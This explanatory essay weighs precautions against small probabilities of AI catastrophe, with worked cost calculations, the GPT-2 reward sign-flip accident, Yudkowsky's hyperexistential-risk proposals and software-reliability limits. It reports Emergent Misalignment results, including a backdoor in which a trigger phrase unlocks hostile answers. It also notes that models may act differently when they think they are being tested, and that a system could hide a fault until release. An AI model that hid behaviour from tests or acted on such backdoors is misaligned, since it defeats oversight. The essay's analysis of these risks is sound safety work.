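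These examples partly support him, but they also show that the burden of proof depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Checking a healthy patient's heart does little harm. Opening the patient's chest does serious harm, and no hospital would do it on the evidence that justifies a check. Evidence that justifies examining a danger therefore doesn't necessarily justify drastic action against it.

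Suppose again that the possible harm is $10 billion. An investigation costing $100,000 has an even chance of finding a cheap way to prevent it. Withdrawing the AI system from use would also halve the risk, but would cost $1 billion. If we ignore the cost of the fix, the investigation is worth its price when the probability of harm is above 1 in 50,000, and the withdrawal only when it is above 1 in 5. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, it would be reckless either to refuse to investigate or to insist on withdrawal.

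Price mostly keeps to the more modest claim. He writes about "taking the risk seriously" and complains that *Nature* refused to do so. His aviation figure goes further, because a limit on acceptable risk could require developers to give up a system that exceeds it. Justifying that requirement would take an argument about what they would lose, because giving up something very valuable raises the break-even probability, even though a huge possible harm lowers it.

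Meeting even a low bar requires some evidence. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises people who defend a bold claim about the far future by giving it a probability of, say, 1% and pointing to the enormous stakes. He thinks a claim that initially looks implausible needs extensive argument before anyone gives it such a probability. He adds that a forecast becomes much less likely when it relies on several such claims. If it depends on three independent claims that each have a probability of 1%, its probability is one in a million.

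Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher Thorstad criticises, replied that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible at the outset, and that neither side may treat its own starting point as the default that the other must refute.

Chappell seems right that neither side's view should be accepted by default. But whoever decides whether to spend the money needs a reason to think the probability is above the break-even point. To justify a cheap copy of the records, the colleague could just cite how often ordinary software deletes the wrong files. He would need much better evidence about this system if he wanted the hospital to abandon it.

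### How small risks add up

An AI system may do millions of tasks, and a risk that is negligible on one task may not be negligible over all of them. Suppose each task fails with probability *p* and the tasks are independent, so a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through one task safely is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* tasks safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

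1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is one in a million, this gives:

| Number of tasks | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

A million tasks produce one failure on average, but the chance of at least one failure is only 63% because some batches of a million contain two or more failures and others contain none.

Language models already work at this scale. People send them billions of queries every day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). If a model answered a million queries a day and each answer had a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, it would give one harmful answer a day on average, though more than a third of days would have none. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025),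 test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, so they would usually miss a failure this rare.

The same formula shows how much the disagreement at NASA mattered. Over 25 launches, the managers' figure implies a 0.025% chance of losing a shuttle, and the engineers' figure implies 22%.

Adding up the risks doesn't always strengthen the case for a precaution, because the costs may add up too. Suppose each failure would cost $10 million, the chance of failure is one in a million per task, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would then prevent $5 of expected harm per task. A check that costs $1 per task is worth doing however many tasks there are. But a $1 million safeguard that protects every task from then on would be far too expensive for a single task and worth buying for a million.

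People can also make a risk look negligible by dividing it into small enough parts. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that the 8 in a million risk of crossing a road once without looking adds up to a much larger risk over a lifetime. At one crossing a day for 70 years, the chance of at least one serious injury is about 18%. A builder who judges each of the hospital system's tasks separately could make the same mistake.

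### When failures have a common cause

Real tasks are rarely independent or equally risky. To allow for different risks, Jones and Tong's team multiply the queries' individual chances of passing safely and subtract the result from 1. They found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to produce the bad behaviour. Suppose ten tasks in a million each have a 10% chance of failure and the rest have none. The average risk per task is still one in a million, and the chance of at least one failure is 65%, about the same as before. But if the hospital could identify those ten tasks, it could remove all of the risk by having a person supervise them.

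Correlation, where one failure makes others more likely, matters more. Every copy of an AI system has the same training, so a flaw in one copy is probably in all of them. The table compares three ways a system doing a million tasks could have an average risk of one in a million per task.

| Source of the risk | Chance of any failure | Average number of failures if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Each task fails independently | 63% | 1.6 |
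| A 1% chance of a flaw that makes each task fail 1 time in 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| A one-in-a-million chance of a flaw that makes every task fail | 1 in a million | 1 million |

The expected number of failures is one in every row. If each failure does the same amount of harm, the expected harm is also the same in every row, and so is the most that a precaution could be worth. Correlation raises the expected harm when failures do more damage together than apart. A hospital, for example, can cope with losing one patient's file but may have to close if it loses a million. Correlation lowers the expected harm when the first failure would already do all the possible damage, as with human extinction, because the chance of at least one failure falls from 63% to as little as one in a million.

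Correlation can also make a precaution less effective than it looks. Suppose the hospital keeps two copies of the records, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of being lost in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. But if the AI system has the passwords to both copies, a single fault could erase both, and the chance could be close to 1 in 100. This is why the colleague wanted a copy that the system couldn't reach.

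Mild correlation between separate dangers matters much less. Shulman and Thornley use Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these dangers are independent, the chance of at least one is 17%. Shulman and Thornley think the dangers may well be positively correlated, but they don't think plausible amounts of correlation would reduce the total by much.

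### The chance of making a difference

The break-even formula multiplies *p* by *f*, so even when disaster is likely, the product is small if the precaution hardly changes that probability. Elliott Thornley makes this point in his post *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026), where "p(doom)" means the probability of an AI catastrophe. His example is the story of the stranger and God's coin flip, in which *p* is 50% and *f* is almost zero.

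This exposes a gap in a common defence of AI safety work. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* replies to sceptics that a 10% chance of extinction is the kind of probability people reason about all the time. That is true, but a person deciding whether to give money or change careers has to multiply the 10% by the share of the risk that their effort would remove. If that share is one in a billion, their chance of making the difference is one in 10 billion.

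Thornley thinks an individual's chance of averting catastrophe is high enough to justify such efforts, partly because his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. But a chain of acquaintances shows only that influence is possible. Somebody would still have to estimate how often a message reaches the end of the chain and changes a decision.

For spending, there is at least a published estimate. In a passage that Reflective Altruism quotes, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill suggest there is plausibly at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. This figure already combines *p* and *f*. At 1 in 100,000, the spending is worthwhile if the catastrophe would do more than $100 trillion of harm, which is equivalent to about 8.5 million deaths at $11.8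 million per death. An existential catastrophe could easily kill far more people than that, so the weak point in this calculation is the 1 in 100,000 estimate.

One reply to Thornley's post argued that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually talking about what society should do, and assume that society could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley agreed that this assumption is safe when the actor is the world or the US government, but thought it far too doubtful to leave unstated when the actor is a single person.

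Another commenter objected that in AI safety, unlike in the alley, a small chance of averting doom comes with a small chance of causing it. People in the field often believe that some of their colleagues' projects make things worse. Thornley agreed that both chances belong in the calculation. An effort with a 3 in a million chance of preventing a disaster and a 2 in a million chance of causing one is worth only a third as much as it would be without the risk, and if either estimate is slightly off, it could do more harm than good in expectation.

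### Why a person and a government can get different answers

Shulman and Thornley work out what the US government should pay for a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. To support the 0.1-point estimate, they imagine a huge number of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

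A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five people in nine, so the programme would reduce each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, it would save 181,500 lives in expectation. The calculation values each life at $7 million, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, and discounts the benefit by 7% a year because it may come only at the end of the decade. The discounted benefit is $646 billion, so the programme is worth its cost even if the government counts only American lives.

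If its cost were divided equally, the programme would cost each American about $1,200 and give each of them about $1,960 worth of safety, so a selfish voter should support a tax to pay for it. But if she alone contributed her $1,200, and every dollar did an equal amount of good, she would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 3 in a trillion. Her own share of the benefit would be worth less than a thousandth of a cent, so a selfish voter should not contribute alone.

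The answer changes again if she cares about everyone equally, because her $1,200 buys about $1,960 worth of safety for Americans as a whole, the same ratio the government gets. The chance that her payment makes the difference is still only 3 in a trillion, so she might suspect a Pascal's mugging. One of the replies to Thornley answers this suspicion by changing the story in the alley so that the stranger collects an enormous number of wallets, which together almost certainly save everyone. It would be foolish to refuse the whole collection because each wallet does so little. The reply is persuasive when the contributions add up, but her $1,200 is wasted if the programme achieves nothing until it is fully funded and nobody else is paying.

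Governments can be in the voter's position too. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, the US shouldn't pay for it alone, because Americans would get only $646 billion of the benefit, but a group of countries should pay for it together.

A company may have an even weaker reason to act, since it can't lose more than it owns. If a firm worth $1 billion causes $10 billion of harm, other people bear most of the loss. The $1 million safeguard that halves the risk is worth buying for society if the probability of harm is above 2 in 10,000, but a firm that counts only its own losses would need a probability above 2 in 1,000. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the firm would expect to save money by going without the safeguard, even though buying it would benefit society overall.

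Economists who study how much societies should spend on AI risk get large numbers, but these depend heavily on how well the spending works. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid the risk, even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates. This result assumes that the payment guarantees a good outcome, which no available precaution does, so it gives the most that society should pay for a perfect precaution.

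In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) drops the assumption that a precaution works perfectly. He starts with a 1% risk of extinction over about a decade and supposes that spending could remove at most half of it, and that removing a quarter of it would take a full year's national income. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of income each year for ten years, even if benefits to future generations are ignored. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the figure is 8.3%.

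Jones notes that spending can be a mistake when the risk is low and the means of reducing it are poor. If the risk is 0.1% and everything else in his formula stays the same, the best level of spending is zero, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. A 1 in 1,000 risk that everyone will die is far larger than most of the risks that airlines guard against, but in this model it doesn't justify the spending because each dollar reduces it so little.

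## A worked case: an AI trained on a reversed objective

All of these calculations need a value for *p*, and a builder can reasonably ask how the harm would come about. The sign flip at OpenAI is a real example of a reversed objective. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) traces it to a change in the code.

The model was GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. The team wanted it to continue passages from books in a positive and happy style. Paid labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the happiest. A separate reward model learned from their choices how to score any continuation. Reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 over two million attempts so that its continuations scored higher.

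Under the instructions, labellers also had to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never choose it, even if it was cheerful. The reward model could therefore also learn what the team wanted least.

### Why the output wasn't gibberish

A score for cheerfulness doesn't keep text readable. When the team trained a model on a similar score and nothing else, it wrote nonsense such as "easily easily easily". So they subtracted a penalty for straying too far from the way the model wrote before this training:

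*R* = *r* − *βD*

Here *r* is the reward model's score and *R* is the total that training tries to raise. To find *D*, we divide the probability that the model now gives a continuation by the probability that its starting version gave it, and take the logarithm. The number *β* sets how much the penalty counts. Researchers call this a KL penalty because the average of *D* over the model's own output is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

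Suppose the model learns to write the same 24 nonsense words almost every time, and the starting version would have given each of them a probability of one in a million. *D* is then about 330. If *β* is 0.1, the value the team used for one of its other tasks, the penalty is 33 points. The team had scaled the reward model so that ordinary continuations averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a very cheerful one might score two or three points. The penalty would therefore be much larger than any reward the nonsense could get.

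Putting a minus sign in front of the whole formula gives −*r* + *βD*, which turns the 33-point penalty into a 33-point bonus. Training would then push the model towards words that nobody would write, producing gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the penalty's two reversals cancelled out and left −*r* − *βD*.

| What training tries to raise | Text that scores highest |
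|---|---|
| *r* − *βD*, as the team intended | Fluent and cheerful |
| −*r* + *βD*, with everything reversed | Gibberish |
| −*r* − *βD*, with the penalty reversed back | Fluent and rated as badly as possible |

This algebra, which Ziegler and colleagues don't write out, fits their remark that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text. If the first reversal had affected only *r*, the penalty would still have worked, and the text would have stayed fluent even without a further mistake.

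The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it had to continue. The researchers were asleep while this happened and found out only when training had finished. They called the result "maximally bad output", which is fair by the standard of the labellers' instructions. Still, the model was small and could only write text, a couple of dozen words at a time.

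OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the company's announcement of the research, gives the same account and suggests the same remedy. On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker who sees a problem can pull the Andon cord to stop the line. OpenAI thought a similar mechanism could have prevented the accident by letting any labeller halt the training. This remedy makes sense only if labellers saw the output during the run, as they did in the team's experiments that collected new judgements while the model trained. If so, people noticed that something was wrong but had no way to stop it. Their honest judgements might even have made things worse, because each new batch would have taught the reward model more about what people disliked, and the reversed training would have steered towards it.

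Another part of the same research went wrong in a more ordinary way. The team trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles, and labellers preferred summaries that copied sentences from the article, perhaps because these were quick to check. The trained model copied whole sentences 98% of the time. The team hadn't meant to train it to copy, but the summaries were still useful, and 29 of the 30 that the researchers checked were accurate.

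### Keeping a system away from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky has proposed a principle that applies to this kind of error. The principle is that the design of a general AI should be widely separated from any design that would produce an outcome worse than extinction, such as an AI that keeps people alive to make them suffer. Two designs are separated in this sense if no small change, such as one wrong sign, turns one into the other. He calls the risk of such an outcome "hyperexistential risk."

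Suppose a team wrote down exactly what people value as a mathematical function, *V*, and built an AI to make *V* as large as possible. *V* would also identify the state of the world that people would hate most, which is where *V* is smallest, and an AI that maximises −*V* would aim for that state. An AI built to make paperclips would have no reason to look for it. Extortion creates a similar danger, since anyone who wanted to threaten an AI that maximises *V* could use *V* to work out the worst threat.

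An obvious remedy is to add a decoy to the objective. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI maximises *V* + *W*, where the worst possible thing in the universe according to *W* is a piece of paper with a certain long code written on it. As long as the AI works properly, *W* has almost no effect, because nobody makes such paper. If a fault reverses the sign of the whole objective, the AI fills the universe with the paper. We would all die, but nothing worse would happen to us. The decoy would also lead an extortionist to threaten to make the paper.

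Yudkowsky thinks this decoy would fail because a capable AI would have a reason to remove it. The AI would see that the only thing likely to cause large amounts of this paper is having *W* in its own objective. If it then designed a successor, it could best prevent the paper by leaving *W* out, and the successor would have no protection against a sign flip. He suggests instead choosing an event that we don't care about but that would happen now and then anyway. Deleting *W* wouldn't stop those events, so the AI would have less reason to do it. *W* would also need a carefully chosen weight, or the AI would neglect everything else to prevent those events.

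Anirandis, a user of the online forum LessWrong, pointed out another weakness. The decoy works only if the fault reverses the entire objective. If it reverses *V* and leaves *W* alone, the AI will aim for the worst state of the world and avoid the harmless paper. OpenAI's accident makes this objection much stronger, because it ended with this kind of partial reversal, with the wrong sign on the score and the right sign on the penalty.

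Anirandis also quoted an idea from the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong that copes better with sign errors. Let *U* measure how good the world is on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *X* be something trivial that the AI controls, such as a lamp that counts as 1 when on and −1 when off. The AI's objective is *X* × *U*. An AI that maximises this turns the lamp on and makes the world as good as it can, for a total of 1. An AI that minimises it does the same with the lamp off, for a total of −1. A stray minus sign anywhere in the product therefore only changes the lamp. But the trick wouldn't help if somebody had recorded the labellers' choices the wrong way round, because *U* would then be highest for the worst worlds.

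Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to keep the dangerous information out of the system. An early general AI should carry out limited tasks and avoid all effects on the world except those its operators have approved. It wouldn't need a complete account of human values, and in particular wouldn't need to know which outcomes people consider worse than death. Reversing its objective would then lead to nothing worse than a world turned into paperclips. If people train the system on labelled examples, he suggests they give death and everything worse the same "bad" label.

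OpenAI's instructions singled out one kind of text as especially bad, which is roughly the opposite of what Yudkowsky suggests. If labellers had treated all unhappy continuations alike, a reversed model would probably have written gloomy stories. But a model trained correctly would then have had no more reason to avoid explicit text than to avoid sad text. Yudkowsky's suggestion has a smaller drawback, because a system that reliably avoids killing people seldom has to rank fates worse than death.

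### Why he cares about a tiny probability here

Yudkowsky doesn't demand this kind of separation from every disaster. A calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is only a minus sign away from one that gets −34, and we accept that and just try to prevent the error. He thinks we have to treat ordinary extinction in much the same way, because any AI powerful enough to save the world would be powerful enough to destroy it if its internal limits failed.

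Far fewer goals would lead to outcomes worse than extinction than to extinction itself. Most simple goals, pursued with enough power, would kill us as a side effect. To do worse, an AI would have to single out particular states that people dread, and designers can choose not to give it the means to do that. Yudkowsky accepts that such a disaster would require bad luck as well as bad design. He still thinks the small probability is worth reducing further, because the harm would be extreme and the range of goals that would cause it is narrow enough for designers to stay well away from.

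In terms of the break-even formula, he claims that *H* is enormous and *C* is small. I expect a builder would dispute the claim about *C*, because the principle rules out teaching an early general AI everything that people value, and giving that up would be a serious sacrifice if it turned out to be the best way to make the system behave well. The principle may also come too late for language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing, including detailed descriptions of cruelty, before anyone gives them a goal. GPT-2 could presumably write explicit text before the accident, and the reversed score only made it do so every time.

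### The argument on LessWrong

In 2020 Anirandis asked on LessWrong how likely a catastrophe of this kind was. Anirandis had assumed that the worst scenarios would take something like a miracle, and had treated them as cases of Pascal's mugging. OpenAI's account of the sign flip then raised the question of whether the probability could still be called very small.

One person replied that the probability was close to zero. To produce the worst possible world, they argued, an AI would need a correct description of what people value and would have to be very good at acting on it, so nearly everything about the AI would have to be perfect apart from one bug. GPT-2 was nowhere near perfect. They also thought that a reversed sign in a future model that wrote programs would make it produce garbage code, which would be mostly harmless. The first argument is good, since each further condition lowers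 the probability. But the prediction about garbage code overlooks what made OpenAI's accident unusual. If a penalty keeps the output close to normal programs, the code could run and do damage.

Another respondent thought that people would switch the system off before it learned enough to stop them. The respondent put the chance at under one in a million that an AI trained from scratch on the negative of the intended objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed. Such a system would usually learn nothing, as had happened to the respondent many times.

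This figure is the probability of extinction if the sign flip has already happened, so it doesn't estimate how often such bugs occur. The question, however, was about an outcome worse than extinction. The respondent explained that the only reason for not going lower was a general wariness of extremely small probabilities. The same person would also give a probability of about one in a million that a mugger who claims to be God is telling the truth, and would still refuse to hand over the money.

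The figure also applies to a system that starts out knowing nothing, unlike GPT-2 and later language models. That difference affects whether a reversed system could hide the fault until its release. When someone raised that possibility, the reply was that deception takes skills the system would need time to learn, though it might be a worry if the system had those skills before it had the goal. Today's models do have many of them first. This removes part of the reason for ruling out such deception, though it doesn't make it likely.

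One participant first put the chance at roughly 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, then lowered it to about 1 in 30,000 after reading the replies. That still seemed far too high for something so terrible. Another defended one in a million on the grounds that the bug had already happened once, at a major AI company, and that greater care might reduce the chance only by another factor of ten or so. This is a better basis for an estimate than discomfort with smaller numbers. But the accident involved a model that could only write short passages, and it is weak evidence of how often a similar bug would end in catastrophe.

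They also disagreed about the cost of prevention. One side said that a sign flip was an ordinary bug that an extra hour of reading the code could have caught. Suppose that hour costs $200 and halves the chance of a $10 billion disaster. The break-even probability is then 1 in 25 million, so the hour is worth it even for someone who puts the risk at one in a million. Even without the risk of disaster, a developer would have good reason to spend the hour, because a reversed sign also ruins an expensive training run.

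The respondent who gave the one-in-a-million figure agreed that people writing the code for a general AI should check it. But the participants weren't writing that code, so they would have to persuade those who were. The respondent expected a campaign about sign flips to convince machine-learning researchers mainly that people who worry about AI are crazy, and thought it would do more harm than good even if the risk were 1 in 30,000. The other side conceded that shouting wouldn't work and that the message had to be more subtle and respectable. I think each side was right about the precaution it had in mind. Checking the code takes an hour, while a public warning uses up some of the credibility that people may need to warn about more probable dangers.

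Anirandis later thought that developers would probably notice such an obvious bug before releasing a system, and worried more about faults introduced afterwards. In one example, which Anirandis credited to the writer Gwern, a programmer changes the meaning of a yes-or-no setting in a database but forgets to update some of the programs that read it. A system still learning from those programs could then start to pursue the opposite of its target. Tests before release wouldn't catch this fault because it wouldn't exist yet.

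### A related finding without a reversed sign

Training a model in one bad behavior can also produce others that nobody programmed. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, a much more capable OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant didn't mention to the user. They then tested it on a small set of questions they had selected, all unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were hostile or otherwise badly misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to those questions.

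The insecure code alone doesn't seem to explain this. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user requested insecure code for a computer security class, the hostile answers didn't appear. The model had apparently learned something from the assistant's secrecy that carried over to other subjects. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. The model then gave hostile answers only when the prompt included that phrase, so someone testing it without the phrase would have found little wrong.

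This case involved no sign flip, and most of the answers to the selected questions were not hostile, so it is a weaker example than GPT-2. But it shows that a fairly small amount of training can bring out behaviour that is fluent and contrary to what developers want, so they can't assume that a training mistake will ruin a model's abilities along with its aims.

### From a known mechanism to a number

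A sign flip deserves more attention than a curse because we know how it can happen and can look for it. Estimating the probability that it causes a catastrophe takes several more steps. Suppose one training run in 100 has a reversed sign, one in ten of those still produces a capable system, and tests miss one in 100 of the capable ones. That makes one undetected case in 100,000 runs. The risk per run would be one in a million if one in ten of these cases led to a catastrophe, or one in a billion if only one in 10,000 did.

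I made up all of these figures, and the accident at OpenAI doesn't provide real ones. It shows that a reversed model can stay fluent and that a training run can finish before anyone steps in. But it is a single published case, with no count of the runs in which nothing similar happened, and the researchers recognised the problem once they saw the output. The accident provides the least evidence about the step from an undetected fault to a catastrophe, which makes a thousandfold difference in this example.

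Without settling any of this, the hospital's builder can set up a dummy database, delete one record and see whether the system's score goes down. If it goes up, he has found the bug. The test takes a few minutes, and he should repeat it whenever someone changes the code that calculates the score.

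## Where such small probabilities come from

The builder can use the test on the dummy database to check for one particular bug. The test doesn't measure how likely the system is to delete the records for some other reason, and he can't look that up, because this system has never deleted them. The LessWrong respondent who put the chance of a sign flip at one in a million mostly didn't want to name a smaller number. The builder could get a better estimate by testing the system many times, reasoning from what he knows about how it works, or asking people who are good at forecasting.

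### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the system does *n* test tasks and never deletes anything it shouldn't. If every task has the same probability of failure *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is almost exactly e⁻ⁿᵖ, where e is about 2.718. Statisticians commonly treat a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of occurring. To find the value of *p* at which the clean record becomes surprising, we solve:

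- e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05
- *np* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3
- *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on *p*, the chance of failure per trial, is about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* trials without a failure. If *p* were higher than that, the builder would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

The bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. After 300 clean tests the bound is 1%, which means the tests can't rule out a risk of up to 1%, though the true risk may be zero. The table shows how many clean tasks it takes to reach smaller bounds, and how long they would take if each lasted a minute and the company ran 1,000 copies of the system at once.

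| Upper bound on failure | Clean tasks needed | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 50 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5.7 years |

Tests can establish a bound as low as one in a million when the tasks are short and a computer can check the results. Low bounds are much harder to establish for a machine that has to run safely for hours at a time. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, a single machine would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

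In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli worked through this problem for programs such as flight controls. A typical requirement is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. One copy under test would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

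One shortcut is for engineers to fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program and let the computer act on the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make the same mistakes. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

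Butler and Finelli concluded that testing can't establish reliability this high. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, agrees that the levels anyone can claim on scientific grounds are fairly modest. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful, arguing that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli's figures also allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested quickly. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second. If a system received only one a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the testing time would fall from 1.14 million years to 1.3. The hospital's system, with its separate, fairly short tasks, is closer to this exception than to a flight computer.

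The rule of three also assumes that the system gets the same mix of tasks in testing as in use, and that it behaves the same way in both. The GPT-4o model that gave hostile answers only after a trigger phrase would probably have passed three million tests without the phrase. A capable model may also notice signs that it is being tested, and two of the models in Anthropic's incidents based their actions partly on whether they thought their targets were real. If a model is more careful when it thinks it is being tested, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

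### How far to trust an argument

The builder may be more confident in his reasoning than in any test, since he thinks the system would have to be insane to delete the records. But his reasoning could contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the probability of disaster if the calculation is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

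P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose we also think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it does. The first part of the formula comes to about one in a billion and the second to one in 10 million. The total is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

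Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both guesses in their own example, which gives about one in a million. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the guess about how likely disaster is if the report is flawed, and they admit this is usually the hardest part to estimate.

The same formula applies to the builder. If his argument is sound, the probability of deletion is zero. Suppose he allows a 1 in 100 chance that he has misunderstood the system's goal or missed a bug, and a 1 in 100 chance that the system would delete the records if he has. He should then put the probability of deletion at 1 in 10,000, which can be large enough to justify a cheap backup even if he finds his own argument convincing.

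Serious flaws are fairly common even in careful work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, although lives depend on it. Even when the arithmetic is right, the model may leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the reactions of one kind of lithium. Sometimes nobody yet knows the relevant science. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone had discovered the radioactivity that helps keep it warm.

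Ord and colleagues point out that an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. This answers the objection that a flaw in the argument behind the estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. The reply doesn't work for larger estimates. If an argument gives a 99% chance of disaster, doubts about it should usually lower the figure.

They also accept that their own paper may be mistaken. But even if there is a 90% chance that we should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% still raises the probability in their example from the report's one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

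### The collider reviews

The fear of black holes that Leben borrowed for his wager was one of several fears about particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people worried that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might turn ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. An influential 1999 analysis used this kind of evidence to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

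Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the analysis was meant to measure. The argument did have a gap, which Tegmark and Bostrom noticed in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed.

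When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original figure. So physicists can reason wrongly and still be right that the machine is safe. The rule of three has the same problem, because any surviving observer would see a long record without extinction.

Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave several arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not endanger the Earth. They argued that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, the holes would probably keep an electric charge, and then the ones made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If that was wrong too, any hole that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this approach because a second argument can still hold if the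 first is flawed. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But Knight and Leveson's results with programmers are a reason not to assume independence, and physicists with the same training can miss the same mistake.

Ord and colleagues still thought the review shouldn't be treated as final. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. Since a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, its probability would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the chance of a serious flaw in the review was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it bold to assume this without an argument. The several lines of defence arguably provide part of that argument, because many flaws would damage only one of them.

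Giddings and Mangano didn't give a probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. That number may well follow from the physics, but nobody's credence should be that low. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the physics is wrong, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster in that case, the probability is 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

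### Checking an official figure

Price's example, the loss of *Challenger*, is a rare case in which events tested an official estimate. Managers had put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers had put it at 1 in 100. Before *Challenger*'s last launch, on 28 January 1986, the shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. For that record, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk of about 1 in 8, which is compatible with both figures. The managers would have needed some 300,000 flights without a loss to support their figure from the record alone.

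The 25th flight killed its crew. A loss within 25 flights was nearly 900 times more likely on the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight than on the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. Even someone who had thought the managers 100 times more likely to be right should then have favoured the engineers by about nine to one. A single accident is strong evidence against the managers' figure, though it can't show that the true risk was 1 in 100.

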